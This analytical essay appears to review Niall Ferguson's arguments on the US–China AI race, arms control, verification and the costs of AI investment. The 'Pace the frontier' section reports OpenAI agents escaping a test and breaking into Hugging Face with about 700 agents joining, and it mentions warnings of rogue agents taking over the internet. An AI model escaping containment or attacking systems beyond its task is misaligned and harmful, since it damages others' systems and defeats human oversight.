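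Krishnan's argument is strongest in the months after a new model appears. Software makers can use the same model to find and fix flaws in their own code, and attackers can no longer exploit those flaws on updated machines. Ferguson accepts that the advantage may return to defenders over time. This is an important difference from 1945, when no similar fix could protect a city from an atomic bomb.

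America's lead in AI is also much shorter than its four-year atomic monopoly. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. More recent estimates look at open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka puts the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills, which worry Ferguson most, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If that lag applies to Mythos, which Anthropic had announced by mid-April, an open-weight equivalent should have appeared by about November.

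These figures may understate the American lead, because they leave out unreleased models. The United States also has far more computing power. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts its share of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 percent, and China's at 15 percent. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run many more copies.

The Soviet Union had no bomb until August 1949, while China already has capable models that are some months behind American ones. Each new American model renews the gap, so Beijing may always be slightly behind. That is a reason for constant worry, but it doesn't create a single moment when striking first is most tempting.

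### The Taiwan forecast

Following Eyck Freymann, Ferguson suggests that China could act against Taiwan without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and daring the United States to resist. American forces are short of munitions after the war with Iran, and control of TSMC would give China the advanced chips it lacks. Ferguson says a crisis is much closer than most experts assume. He rejects the view that Xi Jinping will wait for Taiwan's election in January 2028, citing the "paranoid psychology of any Marxist-Leninist leader" and the growing risk of an American cyberattack.

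Ferguson offers little direct evidence that Beijing sees things this way. He quotes an article by Chen Yixin, China's head of state security, which calls for more work to prevent risks from frontier technologies and for special protection of strategic assets. Many governments could call for the same measures without planning to act first.

The late 1940s provide a better test, because Stalin faced a real American nuclear monopoly. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 and lifted the blockade in May 1949 without going to war. This supports Ferguson's idea that a weaker power may pressure a contested outpost without invading it. It also suggests that such a power can back down when the pressure fails.

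A Chinese move on Taiwan would not remove the threat of an American cyberattack that is supposed to motivate it. Mythos would still be running on American computers, and Washington would have a new reason to use it. TSMC's factories also need foreign machines, parts and materials. Ferguson doubts that anyone would destroy the factories or cut off their supplies, since the United States depends on the factories too. Even if he is right, China would need years to gain computing power from them, and the cyberattack could come immediately.

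Six months after the paper, there is no public sign that China has tried to collect duties on Taiwan's trade or take control of TSMC. Ferguson set no date, so his forecast has not failed, but his argument that the threat is urgent gets somewhat weaker the longer nothing happens. In October he returned to the subject in *Foreign Affairs* with Eric Schmidt and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at Oxford. According to 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu, they still considered TSMC irreplaceable and thought the window for conflict remained open. If the election of January 2028 passes without a crisis, the experts he criticized will have been right.

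### From the Baruch Plan to détente

In 2023, Ferguson judged the chances of a global AI freeze by comparing it to the Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity and carry out inspections, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and objected to the inspections and the loss of its veto. Accepting the plan would have meant abandoning its own bomb program while the Americans still had bombs.

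Ferguson now asks for less than a freeze. His 2026 proposal would allow research to continue, and it copies the partial successes of later nuclear diplomacy, which his 2023 column had already acknowledged. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, limited the number of countries with the bomb, and the superpowers eventually reduced their arsenals. The threat had also become more concrete since 2023, when he was arguing from GPT-4 and novels. By 2026 he could point to a model that broke into real software.

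But an agreement can be necessary and still very unlikely, so this only partly answers his old objection. Ferguson explains that the Soviets refused to discuss limits until they had caught up, and says that China needs to talk now because it is behind. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable when it refused in 1946.

Opponents of arms control give a better reason to think that China would sign. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) believe that Beijing favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. If they are right, Washington would find it easier to get China to sign than to make sure it complied.

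A non-proliferation regime also has to settle who may keep the weapons. The nuclear treaty recognized five nuclear states, all of which had tested a device before 1967. If Washington admitted China to a Mythos club before China had such a model, it would be accepting that China would build one. Excluding China would give Beijing much the same reason to refuse as Moscow had in 1946. The regime would also require more of Chinese companies, because they publish the strongest open-weight models, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

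The larger problem is that Ferguson's remedies don't directly address the fear he thinks might start a war. Keeping Mythos-level models away from criminals would not stop the United States from using one against China. Ending public releases might even make Beijing more anxious, since it would know less about what American companies had built. The superpowers eased a similar fear in the first Cold War by limiting their own arsenals and setting up a hotline between their leaders. Ferguson's argument supports similar agreements, such as a promise not to attack each other's power grids or nuclear command systems.

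### Verification

Satellites can count missile silos, but as Kissinger and Allison had noted, AI is much easier to copy and hide. A data center looks much the same from above whether it is used to design drugs or plan cyberattacks. The National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia (NIPP, 2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent.

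*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is more hopeful. It rejects a total ban on military AI as unworkable, but says states could prohibit particular uses if they defined them clearly and could check compliance. Compliance is difficult to check for any software, though several methods might work.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the nuclear test-ban talks as a warning for AI, but the talks also show how a treaty can get around this problem. In early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept only three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number. That summer they instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without on-site inspections, and did not ban underground tests.

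By that standard, a limit on public release is one of the easier AI rules to check, since anyone can see whether a company has put a model on the market or published its weights. Secret military use would be the hardest to check. A release limit would also apply where companies have the most influence. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) say in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI labs can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. The October essay proposes limits and release conditions for models that pass certain thresholds in cyberattack or biological design, though it says monitoring would be difficult.

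### Lead, accelerate or cooperate

Anthropic drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the American lead. In a paper published on May 14, during Trump's visit to China, it argued that the United States and its allies should try to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, they would close gaps in chip export controls and stop distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. Anthropic calculated that tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It feared that an authoritarian government might otherwise take the lead, and said that a large American lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

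Ferguson thinks such a lead might frighten Beijing into acting. Both arguments assume that a lead of a year or two is decisive. On the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast episode *The AI Trilemma* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country adopts AI across its economy. If he is right, Anthropic has less to gain from such a lead, and Beijing has less reason to fear it.

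Techno-optimists oppose regulation altogether. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that AI rules would stifle innovation and help China win. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspects that large companies want rules so they can form a cartel and police their competitors. This is a serious objection to Ferguson's first remedy, because an agreement among leading firms to hold back products could protect them from newcomers.

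Ferguson's nuclear analogy also partly supports the optimists. He observes that humanity has about 12,300 nuclear warheads but only 436 working reactors, and takes this as a sign of how people use dangerous discoveries. The numbers are not really comparable, since a reactor is a large power plant and a warhead can fit on a truck. Ferguson also says that nuclear power declined partly because politicians overreacted to a few accidents. An optimist could reply that overreacting to AI in the same way would deprive the world of useful medicines.

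In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) takes a middle position. He points out that the two countries cannot yet agree on AI's most serious risks and neither has tools that can show with confidence whether a model is safe. With American and Chinese delegations due to meet that September, he proposes narrow steps to prevent extreme risks, manage crises and develop ways to verify promises. Experts could compare their methods for testing models and keeping models from escaping test environments, without revealing how to defeat a safeguard. American officials could explain in broad terms how companies decided who should have access to Mythos.

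Singer's plan is slower than Ferguson wants, but it fits the history of nuclear arms control better. The hotline and the partial test ban came in 1963, five years before countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty and nine years before the first agreement to limit strategic arms. Even on Ferguson's faster schedule, the two governments would need some way of checking each other before either could safely rely on a larger deal.

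### "Pace the frontier"

In September 2026 the companies themselves began to talk about slowing down. *The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," that swarms of rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the leading companies, common safety standards, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly expressed support.

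Ferguson distrusted this sudden agreement. In *AIpocalypse Now*, he wrote that when everyone starts talking about an issue, the chance of a rational decision usually falls to zero. He reported Sacks's suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI were really worried about liability for a massive cyberattack. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) advised taking Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

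To explain the alarm, Ferguson asked five chatbots for their p(doom), which he defined as the probability that AI could kill all humans within ten years. Grok's answer was roughly 2 percent, Kimi's 1 to 5 percent, Claude's "well under 5 percent" and ChatGPT's about 10 percent. Gemini declined to give its own number but cited researchers' estimates ranging from near zero to more than 50 percent. Ferguson concluded that the models put the risk anywhere from below 10 percent to above 50 percent. He misread the answers, because the higher figure was Gemini's description of what some people believe. No chatbot's own estimate was above about 10 percent.

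The chatbots' answers would be weak evidence even if Ferguson had summarized them correctly. Chatbots learn from what people have written about the subject, so the five are not independent experts. Developers also train them in how to discuss it, and a differently worded question might produce different numbers. If the models have an incentive to understate the danger, as Ferguson suspects, that is another reason not to rely on them.

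What AI systems have already done gives Ferguson better grounds for concern. Anthropic reported in June that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, and that cyberattacks were becoming more autonomous. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Ferguson wrote that recent evidence of what models would do to achieve an objective was the real reason for Anthropic's change of course. In an August column, he had imagined a rogue model escalating a cyberwar between the superpowers into World War III. Such an accident could happen even if neither government wanted to strike first.

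Six days after *AIpocalypse Now* appeared, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) described the commitments as morally binding, which means no court can enforce them. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

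Ferguson's June paper quotes a useful standard for judging the Accord from Andy Hall, who says that effective American self-regulation needs independent experts, consequences for staying out, broad participation, and regulators, insurers or courts to back it up. The Accord makes some progress toward independent experts. On December 3 the White House said that the six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Participation is fairly broad, though Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six. A company that stays out or breaks its promises faces no legal penalty.

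Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the commitments legal force. That would supply the enforcement Ferguson wants, but the commitments cover only controls and audits. His proposal would stop the companies from selling their most advanced models to the public, and none of the six has promised to withhold them.

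## Whether the United States and China can afford the race

Ferguson also thinks the race may cost too much. Money is the main subject of his October essay in *Foreign Affairs* with Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt. They argue that the United States and China have each built a new kind of empire, and that being able to pay for the race may matter more than being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match educated people at all cognitive tasks.

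### AI as an imperial technology

The essay, which 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) published in Chinese translation, defines an empire as a political entity with authority over large territories and populations without their explicit consent. Ferguson had already described the Cold War as a struggle between two empires in Noema's *America Is In A Late Republic Stage Like Rome*.

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt call AI an imperial technology partly because it depends on scarce resources, as older empires depended on farmland, metals and labor. Software didn't face this constraint from the 1970s to the 2010s, when silicon was cheap and an extra copy cost almost nothing. AI has brought scarcity back because models have been observed to improve with more parameters, training data and compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. A country without enough energy, capital and computing power can't compete.

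They also see a center and a periphery. A few American and Chinese companies control the best models. In the periphery, governments run public services on models they cannot inspect, and businesses build products on models whose owners could change the price or cut off access overnight. Congo and Indonesia supply minerals, and workers in Kenya and the Philippines label training data for a few dollars an hour. The new empires draw their power from chokepoints in chips, minerals and models, as Victorian Britain did from coaling stations, the Suez Canal, telegraph cables and the City of London.

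Recent evidence supports only part of the argument about scarcity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates were typically too high. A rival can learn or rediscover an algorithm without buying any chips. If algorithms matter most, the scarcest resource may be elite engineers and data scientists, who number in the hundreds by Ferguson's estimate and can move to another company or country. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and it also limits how many copies of a model anyone can run. It is therefore getting cheaper to catch up with last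 year's models, but it is still expensive to stay at the frontier.

Downloadable models weaken the argument about dependence. According to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), the essay compares AI to the silver that sustained Habsburg Spain and the oil that defined the "American century." But a government can keep using a model it has downloaded, whereas a country has to replace the oil it burns. Models are also available from outside the United States and China. In late October, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). Ferguson had dismissed Mistral in June because its best model ranked 114th on a leaderboard. Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, but an older model may be good enough for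 a tax office.

Running such a model still takes hardware. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 takes up about a terabyte of memory, so it needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The center is losing some of its power over models but much less over chips.

The United States has the best chips and models and deep capital markets, but its grid is aging and it lacks critical minerals. China has plentiful electricity and a huge manufacturing base, and it pays for AI through state banks and debt, but it can't make the most advanced chips at scale. More money would help the United States build power plants, but export controls would still stop China from buying Dutch lithography machines, so finance is probably not the deciding factor for China.

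### The trilemma and the British case

According to the essay, a great power can have two of three things, a technological lead, global commitments and generous welfare, but hardly all three. Its main example is Britain. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first battleship with a main armament entirely of big guns. Because it outclassed every other battleship, including Britain's own, Germany had a chance to catch up. Ferguson and his co-authors write that the arms race forced Britain to roughly double its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as the Liberal government was taking on new social spending, including the old-age pensions of 1908. After two world wars, Britain's public debt was about 249 percent of GDP, and the government sold imperial assets to pay for victory and a welfare state.

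The first half of this story fits the trilemma poorly. Before 1914, Britain kept its naval lead, its empire and its new pensions by raising taxes. The budget of 1909 raised taxes on large incomes and introduced new duties on land to pay for both battleships and pensions. It caused a constitutional crisis, but the Liberals won. From 1912, Germany gave priority to its army again. The doubling also starts six years before the *Dreadnought*. The Admiralty raised its spending steeply up to 1905, then cut it for several years.

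Britain could not afford two world wars. Without them, battleships and pensions would probably not have bankrupted the empire, although Indian nationalists would still have wanted independence. The British case is therefore a better argument for avoiding a war with China than for choosing between AI and pensions. That conclusion is consistent with détente, the remedy Ferguson proposes.

AI also differs from a battleship in that it can earn money. Taxpayers paid for the *Dreadnought*, whereas investors pay for most American AI. Segal puts private investment at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. If AI makes the economy grow faster, the extra tax revenue could help pay for pensions and defense. But if investors lose their money, the government will collect less tax and may have to rescue some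 of them.

### Ferguson's Law

Ferguson already had a way to measure American overstretch. *Ferguson’s Law* (Ferguson, 2025) proposes that any great power that spends more on debt service than on defense "risks ceasing to be a great power." The United States crossed that line in 2024, when it paid about $881 billion in interest and spent about $874 billion on defense. Between the Cuban Missile Crisis and the fall of the Berlin Wall, interest averaged 1.8 percent of GDP and defense 6.4 percent. By 2024, interest had risen to 3.1 percent and defense had fallen to 3.0 percent.

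Under the proposed mechanism, politicians freeze or cut the military budget because defaulting would make it hard to borrow again and cutting welfare loses votes. Rivals notice the weakness and become bolder. Habsburg Spain is one of Ferguson's strongest cases. The crown defaulted on part of its debt eight times between 1557 and 1662, and by 1687 payments on its long-term bonds took up 87 percent of Castile's revenue. *Ferguson's Law* (Hoover Institution, 2026) also includes Britain after the First World War, which fits better than Britain in 1906 because debt interest far exceeded military spending in the postwar period and the country rearmed late.

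Other cases fit badly, as Ferguson partly acknowledges. By one set of estimates, Britain was over the limit for most of the eighteenth century. Debt service took 42 percent of its spending in 1739, against 39 percent for the army and navy, and by 1792 the figures were 55 and 37 percent. Between those years, Britain lost the American colonies but beat France in the Seven Years' War. Ferguson's explanation is that France paid almost two and a half percentage points more to borrow, and that British taxes did not provoke a revolt at home. Both points are reasonable, but they suggest that the interest rate and the tax system matter more than the ratio. The United States was also over the limit from 1790 to 1809 and again in the 1920s, though its power was growing in both periods. All the great powers were within the limit in 1913, the year before they went to war.

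The ratio can also improve while the debt gets worse. Fortune (2026) noted that a proposed defense budget of $1.5 trillion would temporarily put the United States back within the limit, but interest costs are on course to reach $2.1 trillion by 2036. If the government borrowed the extra defense money, it would satisfy Ferguson's Law while adding to the debt burden that the law is meant to detect. The ratio is better used as a warning sign, which is mostly how Ferguson uses it in his 2025 paper, where he says that recovery is rare but possible. The Standard's *Yield surge and Treasury buyback how debt dynamics threaten American dominance* goes further and calls the decline irreversible.

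The economist Andrew Watt raised a more basic objection in a note on the October essay. He agrees that American public finances are a concern, but says that debts in a currency the state itself issues are "not a crushing burden." Because Washington can always create the dollars it owes but can't create electricity or engineers that way, Watt wants to keep the supply of real resources separate from finance. He considers China's electricity a fundamental advantage in the race.

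Ferguson partly anticipates this in his 2025 paper. He accepts that a state is better off borrowing in its own currency than in gold or foreign money, but warns that it may be driven to inflate the debt away. Bondholders then get back less than they lent in real terms and are likely to demand higher interest next time. This is a good reason to worry about the rising cost of American debt, but not a reason to think the danger begins when interest payments exceed defense spending.

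Postwar Britain's experience supports Watt's distinction. Most of its debt was in sterling, and growth, inflation and low interest rates reduced it to about half of GDP by the mid-1970s. The emergencies came when Britain ran short of dollars, as it did in 1947 and during the Suez crisis of 1956. In 1947 it had to suspend the convertibility of sterling five weeks after restoring it. The United States cannot run out of dollars, though foreign investors could still drive up its borrowing costs by selling its bonds.

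### An AI bubble

The companies building AI cannot print money, so Ferguson's financial argument applies to them more directly. In his June paper, he assumed that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years, borrowing a growing share on the bond market. To earn a 10 percent return on $9 trillion, they would need $900 billion of profit a year after energy and depreciation. Ferguson says this implies $2.7 trillion of annual revenue, which assumes a profit margin of one third. They would need $4.5 trillion at a 20 percent margin and $1.8 trillion at 50 percent. If they invested $4 trillion, they would need $1.2 trillion of revenue at Ferguson's margin.

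Even a margin of one third may be optimistic. It leaves $1.8 trillion a year for all costs, and depreciation alone would use up that amount if everything the companies bought wore out in five years. Actual depreciation would be lower because buildings and power lines last much longer, but the companies also have to pay for energy and staff.

Ferguson had raised the same worry in a 2024 Bloomberg column, republished as BQ Prime's *Resistance Is Futile, But Maybe Not With AI*. Sam Altman was then talking about needing $7 trillion for chips and power, roughly a year's federal budget. Ferguson expected competition to push down profit margins, and asked whether the chipmaker Nvidia was a bubble stock. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since reached $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026).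 But most of that revenue is other companies' spending on data centers, so it is not evidence that they will earn the money back.

Much depends on how quickly AI improves. In the column, Ferguson noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for a weak form of AGI from 2042 to 2026 in about two years. He added that large errors about the necessary computing power would hardly matter. If models double in size every six months, a tenfold underestimate costs about 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, and a hundredfold underestimate costs 40 months. (He gave 19 months and three years.)

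Earlier in the same column, however, he said that this growth must slow to the pace of Moore's Law, a doubling about every two years, or training would become too expensive. At that pace, the same errors would cause delays of more than six and a half years and 13 years, respectively. Better algorithms could shorten the delays, but investors with bonds to repay might not be able to wait a decade.

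On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, which left it about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). These losses are serious but not yet the crash that Ferguson feared.

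Ferguson overstated the risk in August when he wrote that a financial crisis "invariably" follows a feverish investment boom. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the United States had a mild recession, but the banks survived because shareholders rather than lenders took most of the losses. Debt turns a fall in share prices into a financial crisis, and the evidence on debt now supports Ferguson more than it did. The Bank of England warned in late November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). If lenders cannot tell who would bear the losses, one company's failure can make them stop lending to the others.

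AI could also damage the economy by working too well. Ferguson's June paper describes a Citrini Research scenario in which AI replaces so many office workers that consumer spending collapses, and by June 2028 unemployment is above 10 percent and American shares have fallen 38 percent. Evidence that AI will replace this many workers is usually evidence against the opposite risk, that companies are building data centers nobody needs.

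### Public resistance

In the 2024 column, Ferguson thought that organized resistance to AI would mostly fail. Textile workers had smashed machines in London in 1675 and Leicester in 1773, and the Luddites did the same from 1811, but the machines still spread. Modern office workers seemed even weaker to him, since only 1.3 percent of American workers in financial services belonged to a union. He thought resistance could succeed when both the public and the elites were frightened, as with human cloning, which he said the United States had banned in 2003.

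The House of Representatives passed that bill in 2003, but the Senate never did. Limits on federal funding, state laws and widespread disgust held human cloning back without a national ban. Cloning also had few customers, while AI companies have millions of paying users and a lot of money for lobbying. The precedent shows resistance can work without an act of Congress, but it is little evidence of how well resistance would work against a product people already use every day.

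By June 2026 Ferguson thought the political backlash against AI seemed unstoppable. He cited a poll in which 76 percent of Americans wanted AI regulated, and noted that almost 80 percent of Trump voters thought it needed more regulation. State legislators had introduced around 370 AI measures that year, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers. In 2025 local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 48 data center projects worth $156 billion. Ferguson had looked for resistance in the workplace, where the Luddites fought, but it has been most effective at planning meetings, where a town can refuse permission for a data center even if it can't stop companies from using AI.

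This resistance raises the cost of the race mainly for the United States, since Chinese officials can overrule local objections more easily. In August Ferguson expected a financial crisis to magnify the public's revolt against AI, but by November the revolt had also begun to worry investors. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors gave several reasons for selling, including the fear that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.
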